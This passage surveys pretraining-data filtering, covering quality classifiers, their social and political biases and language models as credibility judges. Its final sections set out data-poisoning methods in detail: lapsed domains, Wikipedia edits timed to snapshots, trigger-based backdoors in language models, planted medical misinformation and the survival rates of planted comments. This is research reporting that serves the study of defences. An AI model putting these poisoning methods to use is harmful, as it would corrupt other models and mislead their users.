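Applying a single cutoff on a classifier's score changes the mix of topics in a corpus. FineWeb-Edu contains proportionally more about education and history than FineWeb does, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel.

Ettinger and colleagues avoided this in Dolma 3 by ranking pages within each topic and setting each topic's share separately. The report on lead therefore does not have to outscore physics tutorials, and a topic does not shrink because its pages look unlike the reference set. Within a topic, the ranking still depends on how closely pages resemble that set.

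### Carrying English standards into other languages

Some developers have extended these filters to other languages by collecting reference texts in each language, as the FineWeb2-HQ project did for 20 languages. Others have used translation to transfer an English standard.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, took the second route for 100 languages. They translated about 5 million web documents into English, scored the translations with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 41.4% on nine benchmarks when trained on the top 10% of the data as ranked by the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, and 38.5% without a classifier. In tests of models with 8 billion parameters, where only the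 last part of training used the filtered text, the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the average by 0.3 points and the adapted DCLM classifier by 0.6. The network also gave sensible scores in languages absent from its training data.

Sabolčec and colleagues tested whether an English standard discards what other cultures know, and found no general loss. On a benchmark of cultural knowledge, the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter scored 61.6%, and a filter built from multilingual reference texts scored 61.4%. A version trained only on English pages did worse, at 59.3%. The results for single countries are too noisy to support firm conclusions. On French culture, the adapted filter scored 57.1% and the multilingual one 64.3%, but that gap could come from a single question.

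Their conclusion depends on the original English classifier being unbiased. They call the FineWeb-Edu instructions culture-neutral, but this is debatable, because the instructions ask for text suited to "grade school" without defining the term, so its meaning depends on an American company's model.

Other results suggest that part of the standard does transfer between languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that, in Chinese and Spanish, one classifier trained on several languages beat classifiers trained on a single language. The educational standard may transfer less well than DCLM's. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) tested filters of both types on German web text. The DCLM type improved results, while the FineWeb-Edu type did no better than unfiltered text.

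### The case for classifiers

The best argument for classifiers is how much computing they save. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33.6% on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A model of the same size scored about 33% after training on roughly nine times as much text, 350 billion tokens of FineWeb, which had gone through rule-based filters but not the educational classifier. Both scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and an educational filter should help most on exams like MMLU. Still, DCLM's gains extend across 22 varied tasks, and several independent teams have found similar benefits.

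Running a classifier also takes little compute compared with training a large model. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 hours on a single high-end processor.

Quality classifiers can make hand-picked sources unnecessary. The DCLM team replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange. This improved models when the rest came from less strictly filtered web text such as C4, but it lowered the average score by 1.2 points when the rest came from DCLM's own filtered pages.

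A classifier's one advantage over a domain list in assessing credibility is that its scores don't depend on how well known a source is. A careful blog that nobody links to can score as highly as a national newspaper, if the crawler has fetched it.

The main practical objection to quality classifiers has been that they discard too much text. Su and colleagues note that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu remove around 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a long training run. Repeating the same pages more than about four times brings diminishing returns. For this reason, Su and colleagues combined classifiers, and others now use scores to weight pages as well as to remove them.

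### Better test results without a closer match

Nait Saada and colleagues found that many developers have been mostly wrong in assuming that classifiers work because the pages they select resemble the reference set. Their paper appeared in October 2025, and a revised version with a new title followed at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

One experiment filtered RedPajama-V2, a very large web corpus, using five reference sets and a range of cutoffs, then trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the simpler ARC questions, generally rose as the cutoff became stricter, except with a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest cutoffs apparently selected overly specialised text.

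They also measured how well each model predicted the reference set. Stricter filtering should have improved this prediction if the filter was finding text similar to the reference set. For four of the five reference sets, prediction improved at first and then got worse. For two of them, the most strictly filtered models predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. Both measures kept improving only when ARC-Easy served as its own reference set.

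This happens because some documents in any reference set read much like ordinary web pages, so their p_web is high and their ratio r is low. A strict cutoff removes the web pages that resemble them, and the model then gets little practice with such text. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one reference set into tenths by score. As the cutoff tightened, models steadily improved at predicting the top tenth and became much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. Test results improved anyway because the top tenth was also closer to the benchmark questions.

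In another experiment they took the 20% of the corpus that scored highest against OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers. This was enough text to train on without repetition, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the same text as the reference set for a second round of filtering. A model trained on the top 1% from that round reached 53.8%, so filtering towards the reference set worked better than training on it.

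They also question whether the scores form a scale of quality. When they shuffled the words in some documents, training on cleaner text usually helped models predict the shuffled text as well. Training on text with higher classifier scores did not show the same pattern. In one test, models trained on text with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5% did. One of the classifiers had also learned to give short documents higher scores because OpenOrca's documents are short.

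The 2026 version concludes that quality filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad text at scale, and that developers should not expect it to find a small "golden" subset. The experiments used small models and relied heavily on one benchmark, so the details may differ for larger models. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in the best cutoff as computing power increased, which conflicts with the earlier report that developers with more computing power should filter less strictly.

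If the conclusion holds, a high score shows little more than that a page is not junk, and a fluent article about an invented study would also count as not junk. Dolma 3 still repeats its top 5% of pages up to seven times, which assumes that score differences among the highest-scoring pages are meaningful.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Outsiders can still only guess how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score web pages for their current models. OpenAI's description of the GPT-3 filter is six years old. Reflection AI, which released the weights of its Beam model in November 2026, has disclosed more and describes moving away from the public classifiers.

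According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection sorted its pages into mathematics, code, other science and technology, general English, and other languages, and filtered each group differently. It had a language model label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, following instructions that Reflection wrote itself, and then trained a small classifier on the labels. For general English, this classifier removed 55% of the text that had passed the rule-based filters. Reflection filtered mathematics pages with rules alone.

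Reflection then compared classifiers by how often each one scored a good page above a bad one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a random sample of pages labelled by the judge, DCLM's classifier was right 60% of the time, FineWeb-Edu's 66% and Reflection's own 95%. This comparison favours Reflection, whose classifier was trained on the same judge's labels. On a small set of pages that staff had picked by hand to expose particular failures, such as mistakes about well-written documents on taboo subjects, the figures were 65%, 52% and 91%. Because the pages were chosen this way, these figures exaggerate how badly the public classifiers do on ordinary pages.

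Reflection put the most emphasis on another test, in which it trained models on text weighted by each classifier's scores. Its own classifier came first there too. None of these tests checked the claims on a page against outside evidence.

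## What quality scores reward: accuracy, style and social background

Developers judge a quality classifier mainly by how well models perform after training on the text it selects. Other researchers have compared its scores with factual accuracy, exam grades and literary prizes, and have asked whose writing scores well. Gururangan and colleagues began this work in 2022 with the classifier OpenAI used to filter web pages for GPT-3.

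### High school newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description. Their reference set had 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of e-books and a replica of OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit. They compared this with 240 million words of ordinary web text from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The rebuilt classifier correctly separated reference text from ordinary web text 92% of the time on text held back from training.

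To get the same kind of writing from people in many different places, they then collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 US high school newspapers. They used each school's location to look up facts about the area, such as house prices and how many adults had degrees.

An interview with a pupil about to graduate scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. Much of the variation in scores came from the subject. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points (hundredths of the scale) higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

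To study social background, they averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Suppose two schools are alike in size and type, but one is in a wholly urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and the other is in a wholly rural area where 20% do. Homes near the urban school cost four times as much. The coefficients predict this gap:

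| Difference between the areas | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly urban instead of wholly rural | 0.069 × 1 | 6.9 |
| 60% graduates instead of 20% | 0.059 × 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Home values four times as high (two doublings) | 0.010 × 2 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 11.3 |

Larger schools and public schools also scored slightly higher. Under the sampling rule OpenAI used for GPT-3, an article scoring 0.34 had a 1.0% chance of getting into the corpus and one scoring 0.23 had a 0.6% chance. A gap of 0.11 in this range made an article almost twice as likely to get in.

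All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14), so they predict an individual school's score poorly. Many newspapers from poor rural schools must outscore those from rich urban ones. The schools are also not a representative sample, since they all chose the same website template.

It is hard to say which feature of these places matters. When Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the county's 2016 vote to their analysis, it was strongly associated with lower scores. A share 10 percentage points higher went with a score about 1.1 points lower, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant. The researchers prefer the analysis without the vote because they find wealth and geography more plausible influences on pupils' writing than parents' politics. That seems reasonable, but the data cannot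 settle it because rural areas vote Republican so consistently.

### Reliable and unreliable news

Gururangan and colleagues also scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets it rated low. They found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). One high-scoring article (0.93) claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death. Another (0.98) called the pandemic "so-called" and suggested that the global elite wanted to cull the population.

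This null result is informative because the sample was large, whereas a small study can easily miss a real difference. The study used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds, of all possible cutoffs, the one where the share of articles scoring above it differs most between the two groups. If the groups had the same distribution of scores, a difference at least as large as the one found would occur by chance 8.5% of the time. By the standard formula, that probability corresponds to a difference of about 2 percentage points for samples of 9,900 and 7,700. So if the test used all the articles, a developer could have put the cutoff anywhere and kept almost the same share of each group.

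This conclusion has limits. The accuracy ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish true stories, so the test might not detect a classifier that gave low scores only to the false ones. Because articles from the same outlet resemble one another, the 17,600 articles are weaker evidence than the same number of independent articles would be, and a different selection of outlets could produce a larger gap. The test also compared news only with other news, so it doesn't show whether the classifier removes cruder falsehoods, such as miracle-cure advertisements, which may look much less like the reference set.

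### Exam essays and prize-winning books

The GPT-3 filter's scores also agreed poorly with other human judgements of writing. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and found that the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with the official grades (0.12). The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05. The gap between essays with high and low grades was less than 0.08.

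Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction. They even scored lower than a collection of fan fiction. This is unsurprising, since the classifier was trained on encyclopedia articles, news and books, most of them prose. A low score can therefore reflect a text's form rather than how good it is of its kind.

Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these standards is neutral either. They cite a count showing that white authors had won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918. They argue that anyone who selects text as "high quality" adopts a language ideology, a term from sociolinguistics for unstated beliefs about which ways of using language are better.

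### Whose websites score well

*AboutMe* tested ten filters on a much broader sample than school newspapers, using 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their owner. The researchers used these pages to work out each site's subject, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and often its country and the owner's occupation. They then ran the filters on another page from each site.

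For each classifier, the table lists the website subjects with the highest share of pages in the top tenth of scores and those with the highest share in the bottom tenth. If subject made no difference, every share would be 10%.

| Reference set | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
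| Reddit-linked pages | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning and other services (22%) |

Occupations followed the same pattern. With the GPT-3 reference set, 38% of pages from correspondents' sites scored in the top tenth, and 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites scored in the bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower. In occupations that already scored well, pages with more of the occupation's specialist terms scored higher still, but in those that scored badly, such terms made no difference or lowered the score. A home inspector's page about pipes may therefore score no higher for being detailed, even though the detail would help a reader worried about lead.

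Individuals' pages scored better than organisations' pages with nearly all the filters, even when the subject was the same. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. A country's scores were not significantly related to its gross domestic product. These findings count against the view that filters always favour the powerful.

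Results still differed by region, especially for the filters meant to keep only English text. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with eastern Asia as one associated with northern Europe. Such filters sometimes mistook product names, personal names and foreign place names for another language. Some of the pages did mix languages, for example by giving the same text in English and Chinese. For most quality classifiers, a page's subject had a stronger effect than its region.

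All ten filters are older than the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, so the results may not apply to those classifiers. News sites did well under three of the four reference sets in the table, but the study described earlier suggested that a DCLM-style classifier had learned to associate the news format with low quality. A developer who changes the reference set can turn a favoured kind of source into a disfavoured one without judging its reliability.

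### Filters for harmful text

Developers also use filters that target abuse and pornography, such as C4's word list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined the list's effects, and Gururangan and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that filtering by word list disproportionately excludes language by and about minority groups.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on text from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They identified the people named in the text, looked up their gender and origin in a database, and counted the mentions each filter removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

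Part of this difference arises because the list works as its compilers intended, since the Western women it removed most often were pornographic actors. The other filters for harmful text removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, so the differences between groups under those filters were small in absolute terms. The method covers only people famous enough to be in the database.

Quality classifiers had a much larger effect and removed more mentions of men than of women. With Reddit-linked pages as the reference set, the classifier removed about 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. It could not replace a harm filter, because it kept 69% of the sentences that other filters had marked as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences in the test. A classifier trained on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences marked as harmful and 85% of all sentences.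 This may be because news sites and encyclopedias contain a lot of text about war, crime and slavery. The most common match on one of the word lists was "slave".

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They found that developers had become less interested in removing harmful text before pretraining and now relied more on post-training. They found no mention of such filtering in the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, though the developers may still have done it.

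### Misinformation in newer corpora

Evidence about misinformation in newer corpora is less direct than the test of the GPT-3 filter. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They estimate that harmful pages make up 2.1% to 4.1% of such corpora. One of their five categories, "ideological harm", includes health disinformation, pseudoscience and political radicalisation. They separate pages that spread this material from pages that discuss it, such as a BBC article on why some people believe the Earth is flat.

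Misinformation proved harder to detect than pornography. Among 491 pages that experts had labelled by hand, GPT-4o found 57% of those with ideological harm and 87% of those with harmful sexual content. Mendu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate GPT-4o's labels and filter whole corpora. Its F1 score, which counts both missed pages and false alarms, was 0.61 for ideological harm and 0.91 for sexual content. Any estimate of how much misinformation a corpus contains is therefore rough. A filter of this kind would also remove some legitimate reporting, because most of its false alarms were on pages that reported harmful statements or events without endorsing them.

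None of the three corpora had passed through an educational or DCLM-type classifier. Those classifiers might be better than GPT-3's at excluding misinformation, since few conspiracy sites read like school textbooks. But *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* showed that changing a page's style alone can get it past an educational filter, so any protection they offer is probably weak against well-written falsehoods.

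### Political leaning

Some features of the older filters might suggest a political slant. OpenAI's reference set included pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in 2016, according to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite, 43% of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. School newspapers from Republican counties also scored lower.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political leaning of finished corpora. They left out collections of code and mathematics and used two language models to label samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

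| Pretraining corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

All three corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, though the great majority of documents are neither. "Left" and "right" here follow American party lines. The true left-to-right ratios may be higher, because the labelling models were more likely to miss left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. In two datasets used for post-training Olmo 3, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5.

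These figures do not show that quality classifiers cause the imbalance. Dolma 3, whose developers relied heavily on a quality classifier, leans less to the left than RefinedWeb, which used rules and a blocklist of web addresses. If classifiers caused the imbalance, Dolma 3 should lean further left. The comparison is crude because the two corpora also differ in their sources, years and mix of topics. Without the same measurement for the raw crawl, we can't tell how much of the imbalance existed before filtering. Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall leaning.

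They checked the direction of the imbalance by counting articles from news outlets with a known political leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85% of the matching articles in Dolma 3, but this is weak evidence because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were left-leaning.

They also compared the corpora with the models trained on them. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they computed

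(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. The result runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in support). They then measured each model's position on the same issues by asking it whether it agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides. The correlation between data and models averaged 0.88. However, the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably fit a corpus it never saw almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say plainly that the correlation does not establish causation.

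### Language models as judges of reliability

Several newer filters learn from a language model's ratings of web pages. If language models could recognise reliable sources, developers could ask them to rate credibility as well as educational value. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested how far models agree with NewsGuard, whose staff rate news sites against written criteria such as corrections policies and openness about ownership. They gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable".

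The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they did worse with reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Suppose a developer used a model to filter 1,000 outlets, 100 of them unreliable, and it rejected all 100 along with 35% of the other 900. It would discard 415 outlets, of which 315, about three quarters, would be reliable.

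Among outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models also rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues doubt that this reflects a partisan preference. They suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so legitimate conservative journalism looks suspicious when it uses some of the same words. This explanation is plausible but untested. A developer who filtered news with the models' ratings would remove a disproportionate share of reliable conservative outlets.

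Much of the models' apparent judgement seems to come from memory of outlets' reputations, which they had probably picked up in training for many outlets. Google's Gemini scored 0.78 on F1 when given only an outlet's web address, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The homepage therefore added little. A model that rates single pages for a pretraining filter often can't use an outlet's reputation, because the text may not name the outlet.

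Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the larger ones more often gave no rating for an outlet because they lacked information. This leaves developers with the same problem they have with unlisted domains.

Loru and colleagues also compared a model with 50 people who had no training in the task. Both ranked criteria for reliability, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets in the comparison, the model correctly identified every unreliable outlet but had trouble with the reliable ones. The people's verdicts had no clear relationship to NewsGuard's. Both ranked factual accuracy first, but the model gave more weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people gave more weight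 to tone and good writing.

So the models' ratings matched experts' ratings more closely than ordinary readers' ratings did, at least for bad outlets. Loru and colleagues nevertheless argue that models imitate judgement through word associations, whereas human experts reason from evidence. They base this partly on the keywords that models gave to explain their ratings, but such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its answer.

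### "Never meant to detect truth"

A defender of quality classifiers could say that developers built them to remove junk and produce more capable models for the same money, and that the classifiers do both. On this view, criticizing a quality score for failing to track accuracy is like criticizing a spell-checker for missing lies.

This is mostly right as a defence of the engineering. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* observes that data at the scale of pretraining are to some degree unverifiable. A filter that passes reliable and unreliable news at the same rate also leaves their proportions as they were in the crawl, so it doesn't make the mix of news less reliable.

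But the defence does not cover every filter, since *Gaperon* asks its rating model to consider accuracy. The word "quality" also encourages people to expect more than the scores provide. Gururangan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper referred to high-quality text without explaining precisely what that meant.

The defence also does not address the findings about social background. Removing junk should not require scoring an article lower because its author wrote "I" or went to a rural school. Some of this may be an unavoidable side effect of a method that uses little compute. Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifiers can pick up irrelevant features even when developers train them directly on the test questions they want a model to answer better. Developers could still measure such effects before choosing a cutoff, and Gururangan and colleagues recommend a standard set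 of checks.

If quality classifiers are not meant to detect falsehoods, another filtering step has to, and Dolma 3 has no such step. Leaving the proportions of the crawl unchanged can also do harm, because many reputable news sites now block AI crawlers and are therefore underrepresented.

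## Planting text on sites that filters trust

Filters assess whole sites or whole pages, but a single page often has several authors. If the regional newspaper's report on lead passes every filter, a stranger's comment beneath it claiming that the laboratory invented the readings may enter the corpus with it. Someone else could add the claim to the town's Wikipedia article for an hour, or buy the newspaper's web address after the paper closes. In each case, an outsider can exploit the trust that the paper's reporters or Wikipedia's editors earned.

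Poisoning means placing text where developers will train on it, in order to change what a model does. The text has to reach the corpus and then affect the model. In most experiments, researchers have tested one of these steps and assumed the other would work.

### Lapsed web addresses

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten large datasets used to train image models. The maintainers of these datasets publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or name, rather than the pictures themselves, so every developer has to download the pictures from those addresses. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, which the dataset still pairs with the old caption.

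The table gives the figures for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Share a buyer could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. Older datasets tend to be more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it came out, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

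Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have tampered with. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, trying to make a model mislabel ten chosen pictures. For each target they replaced 1,000 pictures, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and the attack worked on 60% of the targets.

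They found no sign that anyone had actually done this. One domain in CC-3M had a new owner and different pictures, but the owner was a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

Six of the datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file does, so that a developer can discard anything altered since the list was made. The check also discards many harmless pictures that sites have only resized or re-encoded. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared have no hashes at all.

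Text corpora such as Dolma 3 and FineWeb are less exposed to this attack because their developers distribute the text itself. Someone who bought a lapsed news domain would have to wait for the next crawl. But other sites' links to the old newspaper would still point to the domain and would probably preserve some of its rank with Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues did not test this version of the attack.

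### Wikipedia edits that last an hour

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers generally train on official snapshots, which appear twice a month for the English edition. If a snapshot captures a bad edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even after an editor corrects the live article. The schedule is predictable, so a vandal could time an edit to be captured.

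Carlini and colleagues estimated how often this would work from 18 months of public edit records, without making any edits. About 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. Allowing for errors in timing, they calculated that planted edits could have entered a snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. The figure was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined. The median was 8.2% and the maximum 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias are quicker to copy, which makes the edits easier to time, and corpora in those languages often depend more on Wikipedia.

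These percentages show how exposed a typical article is, not how much one person could change. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia would block an account that vandalised hundreds of thousands of articles. The records also mix vandalism with ordinary disputes between editors, which may take longer to resolve, but a subtle falsehood could last longer than either.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

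The share of a training corpus that an attacker could poison this way depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) estimated that share at up to 0.27%, given that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for an early OLMo model. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. Even that is an overestimate, because it counts a whole article as poisoned when an attacker may have changed only one sentence.

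### How much planted text changes a model

Whether 0.004% is enough depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, made 0.1% of the text malicious, and then post-trained the models. Three of the four attacks used a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger.

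| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in some models for every prompt with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

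The last attack is the most relevant to source credibility because it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. One poisoned model generated the claim that Texas is smaller than California.

The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the text was malicious, but Zhang and colleagues did not try the other attacks at such low rates. They had at most 4,000 short dialogues for the false-belief attack, so they must have repeated each one hundreds of times, in slightly different formats, to fill 100 million tokens. A real pipeline might have removed many of the copies. Zhang and colleagues inserted the text directly into the training data and argued, without testing it, that the dialogues would pass most filters.

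Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of poisoned training data may be the wrong measure of what an attack requires. A percentage reassures developers of large models because an attacker would have to plant billions of tokens to make up 0.1% of a corpus of trillions. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

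The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, making the triggered output far more disordered than Souly and colleagues' standard for success required. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly worked. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

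Souly and colleagues planted only one other behaviour during pretraining, a switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They did this by resuming training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, and success again depended mainly on the number of malicious examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also made chatbots comply with harmful requests, but by poisoning the later fine-tuning data, which an outsider with a web page normally can't reach. They did not test whether any of the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

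The 250-document figure applies to backdoors and probably doesn't carry over to false claims. Ordinary text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model to respond to it differently. But the corpus does contain many accurate pages about vaccines, which counter a false claim about them. By the same reasoning, a model might learn a false claim about lead in one town's water from very few documents, because few other pages cover the subject, but none of these experiments tested subjects that obscure.

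Alber, Yang and colleagues put AI-generated medical misinformation into a copy of The Pile for a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The US health agency AHRQ summarises the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, one of the invented articles was about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

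The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8% without changing scores on standard benchmarks. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers at that level of corruption contained incorrect information, which is hard to interpret without the error rate of an uncorrupted model. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* points out that the Pile includes high-quality medical collections such as PubMed. Good medical text in the corpus therefore did not cancel out the bad.

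A corpus with the false articles scored as well as one without them on the benchmarks that developers use to choose filters.

TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that attacking a model the size of Meta's largest LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under $100 to generate. That price does not include getting the articles through a crawler and filters. The estimate also assumes that the number of articles has to grow with the corpus. If the pattern that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors also held for medical claims, attacking a large model might take far fewer articles, but they did not test such claims.

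### From the comment section to the corpus

Graf and colleagues worked out how often planted comments would survive a real pipeline if the poster did not know which pages a crawler would collect. They took the offline copies in which they had replaced comments with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, and ran them through the remaining steps used for Dolma 3.

Of the pages that still had their planted comment after text extraction, 5.5% passed the remaining filters. Combined with the two rates given earlier (3.4% of pages have comment sections, and 71.9% of planted comments survive extraction), the chance that a randomly chosen page carries a planted comment all the way through is therefore

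0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or 0.13%

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoor. To get that many, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.00134). The table shows each step for 186,000 pages, using the unrounded rates.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crawled pages | | 186,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,320 |
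| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,550 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| Page passes English filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. Someone who looked only for pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful posts, so the larger figure overstates the work involved.

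Other parts of the calculation favour the attacker. It counts every page with a comment section as open to a stranger, but only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, accept comments without an account, according to a table in the paper's appendix. Counting only those pages, the inclusion rate falls to about 0.03% and the attacker has to try about 820,000 pages. That is still within Graf and colleagues' range of 100,000 to 1 million, and a determined attacker could register accounts.

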